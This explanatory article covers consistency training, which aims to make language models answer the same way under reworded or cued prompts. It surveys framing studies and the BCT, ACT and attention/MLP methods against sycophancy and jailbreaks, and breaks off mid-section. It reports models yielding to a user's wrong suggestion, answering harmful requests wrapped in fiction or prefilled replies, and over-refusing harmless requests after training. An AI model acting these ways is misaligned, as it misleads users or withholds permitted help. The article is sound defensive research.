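# Training language models to choose the same way when a question is reworded

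## Framing-dependent choices and the training loss that compares two prompts

A language model is a program that writes text in response to other text, called a prompt. People ask these programs questions that call for a choice, such as whether to take a treatment, which of two plans to back, or which answer on a test is right. Rewording a question can change the model's choice even when the options and facts stay the same. Consistency training is a family of methods that aim to reduce this dependence on wording. A developer gathers prompts that should get the same response, then fine-tunes a working model (adjusts it on further examples) until its responses to them agree. These methods usually don't need labels for the correct response.

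### One choice in two wordings

Framing is the way a question presents a choice while the options and the facts stay the same. In the standard example, from Tversky and Kahneman's *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981), 152 students imagined a disease outbreak that threatened to kill 600 people and chose between two programmes. The first would save 200 people for certain. The second had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Of the students, 72% chose the first programme.

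A separate group of 155 students read the same story with the outcomes described as deaths. Under the sure programme, 400 people would die. Under the risky one, there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. Only 22% chose the sure programme, even though the options were the same as in the first version. If 400 of 600 people die, 200 live, and the two gambles have the same outcomes with the same probabilities. Every option leaves 200 survivors on average.

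This is a preference reversal, in which people choose A over B under one framing and B over A under an equivalent one. No student answered both versions, so the reversal here is between the majorities of two groups. If the groups were alike, at least half of the students (72 minus 22 points) would have chosen the sure programme in the first version and the gamble in the second. Tversky and Kahneman traced the pattern to how people value gains and losses. The value people place on lives saved grows more slowly than the number saved, so saving 200 for certain feels better than a one-third chance of saving 600. The distress people feel at deaths also grows more slowly than the number of deaths, so 400 certain deaths feel worse than a two-thirds chance of 600.

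The students violated a principle called invariance. *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1986) defines it as the requirement that different representations of the same choice problem yield the same preference. Two descriptions count as the same problem if the person choosing would, on reflection, see them as alternative descriptions of it. Tversky and Kahneman distinguished invariance, which concerns only changes of description, from transitivity, the rule that someone who prefers A to B and B to C should prefer A to C, which is part of the wider question of whether choices are coherent with one another. They noted that one way to ensure invariance is to translate every description into a single standard form before weighing the options, but people do not do this on their own.

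### The same test on language models

An experimenter can ask a language model both versions of a question repeatedly, and the model won't remember its earlier answers. Its answers often vary from run to run, so the natural measure is the rate at which it picks the sure option under each wording. Its "preference" is simply the option it picks more often. A framing effect is any difference between the two rates, and a reversal occurs when one rate is above one half and the other is below.

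Chandramouli and Gernand (2026), in *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, gave six models a version of the outbreak problem and three scenarios with the same structure, about a reserve fund, a storm and a wildfire. Each scenario had a gain wording and a loss wording, with 120 runs per wording for each model. All six models chose the sure option less often with the loss wording, by 27 to 79 percentage points.

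| Model | Sure option, gain wording | Sure option, loss wording |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 38% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 59% |
| Qwen3 235B | 98% | 28% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97% | 70% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84% | 5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 83% | 23% |

Four of the six models reverse which option they choose more often when the wording changes. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash also show a large framing effect, but they take the sure option more often than not under either wording.

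The size of these gaps is less certain than their direction. When Chandramouli and Gernand paraphrased the scenarios while keeping every number and the gain or loss wording, the gap changed by 7 to 50 points, depending on the model. They also doubt that the two outbreak texts are exact complements, because one mentions only the people who are saved and the other states that 400 will die. The outbreak problem is also famous and may appear many times in a model's training text. The gap usually shrank when models could read up to four short information cards about the options, but it was reliably within 10 points in only 2 of 18 combinations of model and card limit. Most of the information the cards added counted against the gamble, so part of the shrinkage may be a push toward the sure option.

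*Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) is the widest survey, testing 82 models from 11 families. It ran each model 20 times on each of two prompts, for 3,280 responses. Option B's share rose from 4.3% under one prompt to 68.8% under the other. Excluding refusals and other unusable replies, the shares were 4.5% and 76.5%.

Those numbers come from two descriptions of a vote in which survival depends on how many people choose each option, not from the outbreak problem. In the first text, whoever chooses A survives, and whoever chooses B dies if fewer than half choose B. In the second, those who choose B die if more than half choose A, and everyone survives if more than half choose B. Each voter's fate is the same under both texts unless the vote is an exact tie, which the second text doesn't cover.

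However, the two wordings are less equivalent than in the outbreak problem, because the sensible vote depends on how others will vote. Choosing B makes sense for someone who cares about the others and expects most of them to choose B too. The second text includes the phrase "everyone will survive", which the other voters presumably see as well, and this gives some reason to expect more B votes. Part of the jump could therefore come from the model expecting others to vote differently, even if what it favours has not changed. The study is strong evidence that wording changes answers, but weaker evidence that it does so for no reason.

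Models also varied widely around the average. Mistral's three models went from never choosing B to always choosing it, while DeepSeek's three went from 25% to 35%, a change too small to tell from chance. Since Wang and Zhang sampled with very little randomness, 20 runs of one model give much less information than 20 separate models would.

Models that write out their reasoning before answering may be less sensitive to framing. In an exploratory split of Wang and Zhang's data, the share of choices going to option B rose from 5% to 81% with reasoning off and from under 1% to 25% with it on, though the two subsets may contain different mixes of models. Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, compared 20 models on choices between gambles. Reasoning models were nearly insensitive to gain or loss framing, while conversational models were highly sensitive, more so than the human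 participants. The paper scores a model as consistent when its rate of choosing an option under losses is one minus its rate under gains. This score suits pairs in which winnings become debts of the same size, so that the better option becomes the worse one. Such pairs are similar to the outbreak test but not quite the same.

This resistance to framing does not seem to carry over to advice. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, wrote 240 high-stakes scenarios in medicine, finance, careers and law, and stated the same probability either as a chance of success or as the matching chance of not succeeding. Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the steady reasoning models in the study by Ge and colleagues, changed its recommendation in about a third of cases. Across seven models the rate was 32.4%. The recommendation could be yes, no or uncertain, and it switched directly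 between yes and no in only 0.63% of cases. The most common change was from "uncertain" under the success wording to "no" under the failure wording.

Zhang and colleagues also tried rewriting the stated probabilities into one canonical form, a remedy close to the standard form that Tversky and Kahneman had in mind. This cut the changes in choice from 34.2% to 6.7% in their repeated-run test. The rewriting has to be done each time the model is used, and it works only for differences that someone has anticipated and knows how to rewrite. Consistency training is meant to make the model itself choose the same way across wordings.

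### Why an ordinary loss does not register a reversal

Training lowers a number called the loss, which measures how far the model's outputs are from what the developer wants. Each step computes the gradient, which is the rate at which the loss changes with each of the model's internal numbers, called weights. It then shifts the weights in the direction that lowers the loss.

In ordinary fine-tuning the loss is a sum with one term per example:

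L = ℓ(prompt 1, target 1) + ℓ(prompt 2, target 2) + …

Each term is usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the target answer, so the term is small when the model already favours that answer. Each term involves only one prompt, which means the model's behaviour on prompt 2 does not affect the term for prompt 1.

A model might pick the sure programme with probability 0.9 when the outbreak question is worded in terms of lives saved, and with probability 0.2 when it is worded in terms of deaths. If the training set has no target answer for this question, the reversal adds nothing to the loss. There is probably no target, because the two programmes have equal expected results and neither choice can be marked wrong.

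Suppose instead that a developer decides the sure programme is right and gives it as the target for both wordings. The two terms are −ln 0.9 ≈ 0.105 and −ln 0.2 ≈ 1.609, which sum to about 1.71. A model that picks the sure programme with probability 0.424 under both wordings has the same loss, because 0.424 × 0.424 is about 0.9 × 0.2. The ordinary loss therefore doesn't distinguish a model whose choices depend on the framing from one whose choices don't. Minimizing it does push each probability toward 1, and at that limit the reversal disappears, but only because the developer has labelled the gamble wrong under the deaths wording.

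Training on labels can even teach a model to reverse its choice when a question is reworded. If the labels were the choices of the students Tversky and Kahneman surveyed, the loss would be lowest for a model that chose the sure programme 72% of the time under one wording and 22% under the other.

All prompts pass through the same weights, so training on one wording often changes the answers to another. This may make the answers agree as a side effect, even though the loss does not reward agreement.

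### A loss with two prompts in one term

The remedy is a term that contains both answers. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, write the general form as

L(θ) = E[ d( f_θ(x, τ₁), f_θ(x, τ₂) ) ]

Here x is the underlying question, and τ₁ and τ₂ are two variants of it, such as the "saved" wording and the "deaths" wording. θ is the model's weights, f_θ is any chosen measure of the model's behaviour on a variant, and d is a distance between two such measurements. E is the average over questions and pairs of variants. The formula does not include a correct answer.

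Anyone who uses this loss must choose which prompts to pair, and that choice determines what the model learns to ignore. If two paired prompts differ in a fact that matters, the loss penalizes the model for responding to that fact.

The training loss can compare the words of the answer, as in bias-augmented consistency training (BCT), the method in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought* (Chua, Rees and colleagues, 2024). It can also compare activations, the numbers that the network computes internally on its way to an answer. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (Han, Fujimoto and colleagues, 2026) compares how probable the same answer is under two prompts, and *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (Imran, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) compares how often a chosen behaviour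 occurs. These are different requirements. For example, a model that takes the sure programme 55% of the time under both wordings has no gap in its rates, yet two answers, one drawn under each wording, will differ about half the time.

The choice of distance measure matters less for the basic idea. Squaring the gap penalizes large disagreements far more than small ones. A gap of 0.7 gives a penalty of 0.49, while a gap of 0.1 gives a penalty of 0.01.

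The remaining choice is whether one side of the pair serves as the reference, the value toward which training pulls the other side. A cue is text added to a prompt that pulls the answer one way, such as a user's remark that the answer is probably A. The clean prompt is the question without the cue, and the wrapped prompt is the same question with it. In many applications, the clean prompt is the obvious candidate for the reference. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, use this pairing for user opinions and for role-play stories meant to get harmful answers from a model. They assume that the model behaves well on the clean prompt, so its behaviour there can be the target for the wrapped prompt.

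The reference can also be the longer text. To get models to mention safety facts unprompted, Han and colleagues train them on a prompt that omits the relevant fact, and the reference is the prompt that includes it.

### Which answer moves

In the outbreak example, if the model chooses the sure programme with probability p = 0.9 under the "saved" wording and q = 0.2 under the "deaths" wording, the squared-gap penalty is (p − q)² = 0.7² = 0.49.

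Without a reference, the penalty depends on both p and q. Its rate of change is 2(p − q) = 1.4 with respect to p and −1.4 with respect to q, so a gradient step lowers p and raises q by equal amounts. If training could set the two probabilities directly, a step of size 0.1 would give p = 0.76 and q = 0.34, and the penalty would fall to about 0.18. Further steps would bring both probabilities to their midpoint, 0.55.

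When one of the two numbers serves as a reference, the computation treats it as a constant, although the model produced it. This operation is called a stop-gradient and is written "sg" in formulas. The penalty becomes (sg(p) − q)². Its value is still 0.49, but its rate of change with respect to p is now treated as zero, so the penalty moves only q.

| Reference | p after one step | q after one step | Where both end |
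| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.76 | 0.34 | 0.55 |
| Saved wording | 0.90 | 0.34 | 0.90 |
| Deaths wording | 0.76 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

Imran and colleagues include the same option in their method. If one prompt is the reference, the other prompts' rates move toward its rate, and if every prompt is a reference, all the rates move toward their mean.

This arithmetic is more complicated in a real model because training adjusts weights, which produce a score for each option that an S-shaped curve turns into a probability. The curve is flatter at p = 0.9 than at q = 0.2, so the same penalty initially moves q about three times as fast as p. If the scores could move independently, then without a reference the two probabilities would meet near 0.69 instead of 0.55. The penalty is zero wherever p equals q, so the value they settle on depends on training details that nobody chose with this question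 in mind.

A stop-gradient alone does not keep the reference fixed. It blocks the gradient through p, but the update that raises q changes weights that also produce p, so p and the target may drift together. Irpan and colleagues avoid this in their activation method by computing the reference with a frozen copy of the model's initial weights. The target would then stay at 0.9 even if the model being trained had drifted to 0.8 on the saved wording.

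None of this determines which row of the table is preferable. When a user's guess is added to a question, the clean prompt is a defensible reference. But the two outbreak texts don't differ by an added cue, and there is no more reason to treat "200 will be saved" as the plain question than "400 will die". Using the saved wording as the reference produces a model that nearly always plays safe, while using the deaths wording produces one that usually gambles, and the penalty ends at zero in both cases.

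## Copying the answer, or the activations, produced without the cue

Bias-augmented consistency training (BCT) saves the text of the model's answer to a prompt without the cue, then fine-tunes the model to give the same answer when the cue is present. Activation consistency training (ACT) instead trains the model to reproduce its internal activations from the prompt without the cue.

### Fine-tuning a model on its own uncued answer

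Chua and colleagues designed BCT for models that write out their reasoning before they answer, because that reasoning can shift to support the answer a cue suggests without mentioning the cue. In one of their examples, GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, was asked about oil spills and plants. Without a cue, it reasoned that spills usually reduce the available nutrients, and it chose A. With a cue toward B, it argued that oil can break down and add nutrients on balance. Someone who saw only one of these explanations would have no reason to suspect it.

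The procedure has three steps:

1. The model answers a multiple-choice question from the clean prompt. The developer saves the whole response, including any reasoning.
2. A script picks one of the answer options at random and adds a cue toward it, such as a remark that the user thinks the answer is C but would like to hear the model's view.
3. Fine-tuning raises the probability that the model gives the saved response to the wrapped prompt.

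In symbols, the loss for one question is

L_BCT(θ) = −Σₜ ln p_θ(yₜ | x_wrapped, y₁ … yₜ₋₁), with y drawn from p_θ₀( · | x_clean)

Here y is the saved response, split into tokens (words or pieces of words), and θ₀ is the model's weights before training. This is the ordinary fine-tuning loss with a different source of targets. It needs no explicit stop-gradient because y is stored text, so no gradient can flow through it.

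The saved response is a random draw, so the training target reflects the model's uncertainty. Suppose the model picks A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time on the clean prompt, and the cue in the wrapped prompt reverses those shares. Averaged over many draws, the loss on the choice of letter is −0.7 ln 0.3 − 0.3 ln 0.7 ≈ 0.95. It reaches its minimum, about 0.61, only when the model also picks A 70% of the time on the wrapped prompt. The data contain one draw per question, so in practice the averaging happens across similar questions.

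BCT doesn't need correct answers, because its target is the model's own answer without the cue. Many of the saved answers were wrong. GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy on the training questions ranged from 91% on a set of easy science questions to 59% on a set of hard reasoning puzzles. BCT does nothing to correct these mistakes and is meant only to stop the cue from causing more.

Chua and colleagues see this as the method's main advantage, because correctness can be hard to judge. They read 971 written-out answers to questions from MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam in academic and professional subjects, and counted how often the model argued coherently for the answer that a cue favoured. It did so in 27.2% of GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers before BCT and 15.1% after. A human rater who could not check the premises might well approve of these arguments, and training on that approval would then reward them.

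Choosing the suggested option at random also matters, because if the cue always pointed to a wrong answer, the model could lower its loss by learning to avoid whatever the user suggests. A random cue carries no information about the saved answer, so the model does best by ignoring it.

To vary the cue, Chua and colleagues had GPT-4 write 64 paraphrases of it, moved it to different places in the prompt, and added a negated version in which the user doubts an answer. The template for the negated version names the correct option, so this part of the data seems to have used labels, an exception to the otherwise label-free design.

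### Results on the cue that BCT trained against

The training set had 10,000 pairs, half with written-out reasoning and half with a direct answer. Chua and colleagues added another 10,000 examples of ordinary instruction-following, again with responses from GPT-3.5 Turbo itself. The extra examples guard against the model learning to disregard users in general, which might happen if every training prompt contained a remark it should disregard. On MT-Bench, a test of instruction-following scored out of 10, the model scored 8.35 before training, 8.41 after training with the extra data, and 8.25 after training without it.

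They also trained a control model on clean prompts paired with its own responses to them, with the same mix of formats and number of tokens. This self-training control separates the effect of pairing cued prompts with clean responses from the effect of fine-tuning a model on its own output.

The test used 600 questions from four question sets excluded from training. Every cue pointed to a wrong option. GPT-3.5 Turbo chose that option 12.5% of the time without a cue, and the biased reasoning rate (BRR) is the increase over this figure when the cue is present.

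| Model | Picks the cued wrong option | BRR | Accuracy with the cue |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo before fine-tuning | 35.5% | 23% | 48.0% |
| Self-training control | 29.0% | 16% | 50.2% |
| BCT | 15.6% | 3% | 59.0% |

BCT removed 86% of the cue's effect. About a third of the drop also appeared in the control, so comparing BCT only with the original model would have overstated what the pairing contributes. Accuracy on cued questions rose almost to the 61.7% that the original model reached without a cue. The BCT model still picked the cued option slightly more often than 12.5%, whereas a model that had learned to avoid the user's suggestion should have picked it less often than that.

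The BRR on this cue was still only about 5% when 2,000 of the 100,000 training examples were BCT pairs. The control and BCT models were about equally accurate on clean prompts, and both were slightly less accurate than the original model.

These results concern new questions with a familiar kind of cue. The reduction on held-out cues was smaller, averaging 37%.

### Matching activations instead of words

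ACT, which Irpan and colleagues introduced, compares a transformer's activations on the two prompts. A transformer processes text through a stack of layers. For each token, it carries a list of numbers called the residual stream from layer to layer, and every layer takes this list as input and adds to it. The activations here are the contents of the residual stream after each layer.

Before training anything, Irpan and colleagues tested whether matching these activations would help. They recorded the activations of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, on a clean prompt. They then ran it on the wrapped prompt and replaced its activations with the recorded ones, a technique called activation patching. The model avoided the user's wrong suggestion in 86% of cases with patching and 49% without it. They attribute the remaining 14% to plain factual errors and to the cue itself, which the model could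 still read once the patching stopped and it began its response.

Patching only the twentieth layer raised the figure to just 65%. The cue's tokens remain in the text, so later layers can still draw on them. Irpan and colleagues therefore chose to match activations at every layer. It is unclear which token positions the test patched. The method section describes patching all of them, but a diagram in the same paper shows patching only at the tokens that both prompts end with.

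Patching is no use as a defence because it needs the clean version of every prompt at the moment of use, and nobody can reliably strip the cues from whatever users type. ACT instead changes the weights so that the model produces something close to the patched state by itself. Its loss is

L_ACT(θ) = E_{t,l} [ ‖ h_{θ,t,l}(p_wrapped) − sg( h_{θ_init,t,l}(p_clean) ) ‖² ]

h_{θ,t,l}(p) is the residual stream, a list of numbers, at token position t and layer l when the model reads prompt p. The squared double bars mean the squared distance between two such lists, which is the sum of the squared differences between their corresponding numbers. E averages over all layers and over the token positions being compared. The stop-gradient sg and the initial weights θ_init keep the target fixed while the model changes.

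The two prompts have different lengths, so their token positions need matching. In early experiments, training on all positions made the model's behaviour diverge. Irpan and colleagues then restricted the loss to the longest ending that the two prompts share. If the user's remark comes before the question, the shared ending is the question. The loss excludes the remark because it has no counterpart in the clean prompt. The remark can still change the activations on the question's tokens, since a transformer's activations at each token depend on the tokens before it, and the loss penalizes those changes.

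This restriction limits ACT when the cue comes last. Every prompt ends with the same end marker, so the two prompts always share at least one final token, but they may share little more. In the outbreak problem, the wordings differ inside the options, so the two texts share almost no ending beyond the final request to choose, and ACT could match activations on only a few tokens.

ACT does not use the response, so it does not directly teach the model what to answer. Irpan and colleagues multiplied the ACT loss by 0.0001 because even small gradients on activations could change behaviour a great deal.

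### BCT and ACT against two alternatives

Irpan and colleagues compared the two methods on four open Gemma models and on Gemini 2.5 Flash with its reasoning mode off. Gemma 3 27B has about 27 billion weights, and the other Gemma names follow the same pattern. The researchers also tested two other methods. One was direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of responses and raises the probability of the better one relative to the worse one. Here the better response was the model's answer to the clean prompt, and the worse one was its answer to the wrapped prompt. The other method was plain fine-tuning on answers written by an older model, which was GPT-3.5 Turbo in this test.

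In the table below, the first number in each cell is the percentage of cued MMLU questions on which the model did not choose the wrong answer the user suggested. The second is its accuracy on MMLU with no cue. The margins of error are about one point.

| Model | No training | Older model's answers | DPO | ACT | BCT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9 / 61.0 | 61.8 / 52.8 | 72.0 / 60.9 | 64.0 / 58.6 | 61.7 / 61.6 |
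| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4 / 76.9 | 70.3 / 77.3 | 71.9 / 77.2 | 82.4 / 77.7 | 80.0 / 78.7 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1 / 65.9 | 64.0 / 65.3 | 66.1 / 65.3 | 73.3 / 66.5 | 74.0 / 66.0 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8 / 81.4 | 73.0 / 79.7 | 72.5 / 82.9 | 80.1 / 83.3 | 79.5 / 82.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0 / 90.3 | 81.4 / 66.4 | 73.0 / 89.6 | 86.7 / 87.8 | 89.2 / 89.1 |

On the three larger Gemma models, BCT and ACT both raised resistance to the cue by 10 to 12 points, and accuracy stayed level or rose slightly. Irpan and colleagues conclude that the two methods work equally well against sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user.

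The result for Gemini 2.5 Flash is weaker than that summary suggests. The model already resisted the cue 86% of the time. BCT raised this by about three points and lowered accuracy by about one point. ACT raised it by less than one point, which is within the margin of error, and lowered accuracy by 2.5 points, which is outside it. DPO made the model considerably more likely to follow the user, possibly because a model that rarely follows the cue gives much the same answer to both prompts, so DPO's "better" and "worse" responses differ mostly in irrelevant ways.

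The gains are also smaller than those Chua and colleagues found, although the two studies use different measures. MMLU questions have four options, so Gemma 3 27B would choose the suggested option on about 6% of questions even if it ignored the cue and spread its errors evenly. Allowing for this, the cue swayed the model on roughly 26% of questions before training and 15% after BCT. That is a reduction of a little under half, compared with a reduction of 86% in the earlier study. The studies used different models, tuning and test questions, and the figures don't show which of these explains the smaller gains.

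Irpan and colleagues describe training prompts in which the user always prefers an incorrect answer, which drops the safeguard of the random option. The user's suggestion is also always wrong in this test, so a model that learned to distrust it would score well, and some of the improvement may come from that distrust.

The same comparison for refusals of harmful requests came out differently. The clean prompt is the plain request, and the wrapped prompt embeds it in other text, such as a piece of fiction. Irpan and colleagues kept only cases where the model refused the clean version and answered the wrapped one, which left between 830 and 1,330 training examples per model. They then measured how often the model answered wrapped harmful requests from ClearHarm, and how often it answered harmless requests that look harmful from WildJailbreak. Each cell below gives the first percentage, which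 should be low, followed by the second, which should be high.

| Model | No training | Older model's answers | DPO | ACT | BCT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 2 2B | 54.4 / 95.2 | not run | 2.2 / 88.6 | 16.9 / 93.3 | 2.1 / 92.2 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 71.3 / 93.3 | not run | 1.8 / 88.5 | 13.5 / 95.2 | 3.5 / 90.5 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 88.8 / 98.1 | 3.9 / 81.9 | 20.8 / 91.4 | 72.4 / 100.0 | 33.7 / 92.4 |
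| Gemma 3 27B | 76.4 / 97.1 | 6.1 / 69.9 | 5.6 / 76.2 | 56.3 / 100.0 | 11.0 / 89.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 67.8 / 98.1 | 11.2 / 87.5 | 3.5 / 63.8 | 52.2 / 95.2 | 2.9 / 73.1 |

BCT cut harmful answers far more than ACT did on every model. On Gemini 2.5 Flash it nearly eliminated them, but the model then refused about a quarter of the harmless requests. ACT kept refusals of harmless requests low but left most of the harmful answers in place on the three newest models.

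The harmless set has only 105 requests, so the 73.1% for BCT on Gemini has a margin of error of about nine points. ACT did worse on a second set of harmless requests, lowering Gemini's answer rate from 89.5% to 81.4%, but that set is even smaller. Irpan and colleagues chose each model's training settings by a score that balances harmful and harmless cases, and they report that other BCT settings gave smaller gains with fewer needless refusals.

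ACT's loss covers the prompt and BCT's covers the response, so the two can be combined. On Gemini, the combination performed about the same as BCT alone. Irpan and colleagues suspect that BCT's gradient was much larger than ACT's because the ACT loss had a very small weight.

### Two kinds of staleness

Irpan and colleagues argue for consistency training partly because fine-tuning on a fixed set of model answers causes problems when those answers go out of date. They call one such problem specification staleness, where the answers reflect a policy the developer has since changed. If a company decides that refusals should be more direct but its training set still holds thousands of apologetic ones, each new round of fine-tuning pushes the model back toward the old policy. The other problem is capability staleness, where an older, weaker model wrote the answers and training on them makes a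 newer model worse.

BCT avoids both by generating its targets from the current model just before fine-tuning. If the developer has changed how the model behaves on plain prompts, the new behaviour carries over to the wrapped ones without anyone rewriting the data. The experiments do not test this argument about specification staleness, which follows from how the method works.

The experiments test capability staleness, with mixed results. In the sycophancy experiment, fine-tuning on answers from GPT-3.5 Turbo, a model several generations older, lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's MMLU accuracy from 90.3% to 66.4%. In the refusal experiment, the older answers came from each model's immediate predecessor (Gemini 2.0 Flash for Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemma 2 for Gemma 3), and accuracy fell only slightly short of training on fresh answers. MMLU accuracy with older and fresh answers was 64.3% against 65.9%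 for Gemma 3 4B, 81.1% against 82.7% for Gemma 3 27B, and 84.9% against 85.4% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, where the difference is within the margin of error. Training on the older answers also left Gemini more willing to answer harmless requests than BCT did. Answers one generation old may be good enough for many purposes.

Those MMLU figures have no untrained baseline, but the untrained Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 90.3% in the sycophancy experiment. If the two tests are comparable, refusal training lowered this model's accuracy by around five points even with fresh answers.

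Irpan and colleagues, who did the work at Google DeepMind, judge BCT the easier of the two methods to put into production because it needs no access to a model's internal activations. In a shorter account of the research, Irpan, Turner and colleagues recommend BCT as a way to simplify training pipelines. Neither they nor Chua and colleagues report that a released model was trained with BCT.

### Matching attention patterns and MLP states

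ACT compares the residual stream, but one can also compare the parts of a transformer layer separately. Attention heads move information between tokens. For each token, a head spreads a total weight of 1 over that token and the ones before it, and the weights determine how much the head copies from each. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) then processes each token on its own. In *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026) built a training method for each part.

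Attention consistency training (AttCT) penalizes differences in attention weights between the clean and wrapped prompts. The cue can cause such differences by shifting a head's weight from the question to the user's remark. AttCT measures them with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each of two distributions with their average. If a head splits its weight 0.8 to 0.2 between two tokens on the clean prompt and 0.2 to 0.8 on the wrapped one, the average is 0.5 to 0.5 and the divergence is about 0.19. The divergence can never exceed 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2), even when the two distributions put their weight on entirely different tokens. In tests of seven candidate losses, the Jensen–Shannon divergence gave the smoothest training.

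MLP consistency training (MLPCT) compares activations in the middle of the MLP using cosine distance, which depends on the directions of the two activation vectors and ignores their size. Training changes only the attention weights, so it can lower the loss only by changing what information the attention heads pass to the MLP. For both methods, Gautam and colleagues trained an adapter, a small add-on to the network. Switching the adapter off restores the original model, which supplies the fixed reference.

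The choice of distance made a large difference for MLPCT. On Gemma 3 4B, training lowered the BRR from 53% to 7% with cosine distance, to 16% with squared error, and to 36% with squared error on lists first rescaled to equal length. Matching all layers worked better than matching the last half or the last quarter, in line with what Irpan and colleagues saw when patching. AttCT worked just as well on only the last quarter of the layers.

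Gautam and colleagues compared all four methods on MMLU questions containing a cue toward a wrong answer. The table gives the BRR as a percentage, where zero means the cue has no effect.

| Model | Before training | BCT | ACT | AttCT | MLPCT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 3 4B | 52.0 | 52.4 | 0.1 | 1.3 | 3.9 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 45.1 | 41.3 | −0.8 | 0.3 | 2.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20.2 | 18.9 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 1.4 |
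| Qwen3 4B | 37.8 | 24.2 | −0.2 | 8.6 | 7.2 |
| Qwen3 8B | 19.8 | 24.5 | 1.1 | 1.7 | 2.5 |

The three methods that match internal states nearly eliminated the cue's effect, and clean MMLU accuracy barely changed. BCT hardly reduced the effect, which contradicts both earlier studies. On Gemma 3 4B, Irpan and colleagues had found BCT and ACT equally good, though neither came close to eliminating the effect.

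The training set-up probably explains much of this. Gautam and colleagues gave every method one pass over 4,000 prompts with a small adapter, whereas Irpan and colleagues searched for the best learning rate (the size of each training step) for each method separately. Gautam and colleagues report extensive tuning for their two new methods and none for BCT, so BCT may have had too little training to take effect. The table is good evidence that matching internal states can remove this cue's effect with little training, but poor evidence that BCT cannot.

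The refusal results differ in the same way. After BCT, Gemma 3 27B complied with 51% of wrapped ClearHarm requests, compared with 49% before training. Irpan and colleagues had reduced the same model's rate from 76.4% to 11.0% on their own version of the test. AttCT lowered Gemma's rate to 24% but raised Qwen3 4B's from 6% to 27%.

### When the influence enters after the prompt

Some influences come from outside the prompt. For example, some interfaces let a user write the opening words of the model's reply, which the model then continues. An opening that sounds like agreement can lead a model to answer a request it would otherwise refuse. ACT, AttCT and MLPCT have no training signal in this case, because a transformer's activations at each token depend only on that token and earlier ones, so the opening words don't change the activations on the prompt.

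The activations at each token depend only on that token and earlier ones. The clean sequence is the prompt, and the wrapped sequence is the prompt followed by the added opening. At every position in the prompt, the text so far is the same in both sequences, so the activations, attention weights and MLP states are identical. The squared distance in the ACT loss is then ‖h − h‖² = 0. Its gradient is proportional to h − h, so it is also zero, and a training step changes nothing.

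BCT compares outputs, and the added opening does change what the model is likely to write next. Gautam and colleagues adapted BCT to this case by training the model's next-token probabilities, at each position along the added opening, toward those of the original model at the point where its own reply would have begun. They measured how much the added opening increased harmful answers. Without training, the increase was 52 points on Llama 3.1 8B and 36 points on Gemma 3 27B. BCT brought both to zero on 50 test cases, while AttCT left them at 46 and 36.

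ACT ended at 50 on Llama and 80 on Gemma. A loss of exactly zero would not have changed the weights, so something else in the Gemma run must have made that model worse, and Gautam and colleagues do not identify it. BCT's training also included a small extra loss on refusal examples from a public data set, so its drop to zero is not purely the effect of consistency with the model's own clean behaviour.

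Long conversations cause a related problem. Gautam and colleagues had a user reject every answer from Gemma 3 27B for 20 turns, after which 62% of its replies to open-ended requests contained strongly frustrated language. The clean prompt was only the original question, so the activation methods had no sensible target for the earlier replies and rejections, which made up most of the text they were matching. All three methods raised the rate of strongly frustrated replies to between 85% and 90%. BCT instead trained the model to give a calm reply to the original question, sometimes edited for tone by another model, and the rate fell to zero. In their summary of the work, Gautam, Shah and colleagues recommend matching internal states only when each affected token has a counterpart in the clean prompt, and using BCT when the failure develops over the course of the response.

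## Scoring the model's current answers, and matching rates of choice

BCT saves its target answers once, before training starts, so during training the model only learns to continue answers that it wrote without the cue. After training, when a prompt contains a cue, the model's reasoning may begin with something the saved answers never contain, such as a remark that the user seems sure of D. BCT doesn't train the model to get from such a remark back to the right answer.

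Han and colleagues give an example of this from Qwen3-8B, a small open model from Alibaba, after BCT-style training. The question asked which of four factors raises the risk of lung cancer, and the user added that a leading expert favoured saturated fat. The model recalled the trial that linked beta-carotene supplements to lung cancer and identified them as the answer the evidence supported. It then reasoned that the user had told it to follow the expert, and answered saturated fat. Han and colleagues chose the example to illustrate their argument, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

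Two methods from 2026 train a model on answers it writes during training. On-policy consistency training (OPCT), from Han and colleagues, scores every token of each answer. "On-policy" is a term from reinforcement learning (training by reward) for learning from what the model currently does. Rate matching consistency training (RMCT), from Imran and colleagues, uses only the rate at which a chosen behaviour occurs across many answers.

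### Scoring a fresh answer token by token

OPCT begins with two identical copies of the model and freezes one of them. Each training step then has three parts:

1. The copy in training answers the wrapped prompt, usually several times.
2. The frozen copy processes each of those answers. For every token, it computes how probable that token would be after the clean prompt and the same answer so far.
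3. An update makes a token less probable if the copy in training rated it higher than the frozen copy did, and more probable in the opposite case.

The score for the token at position t is

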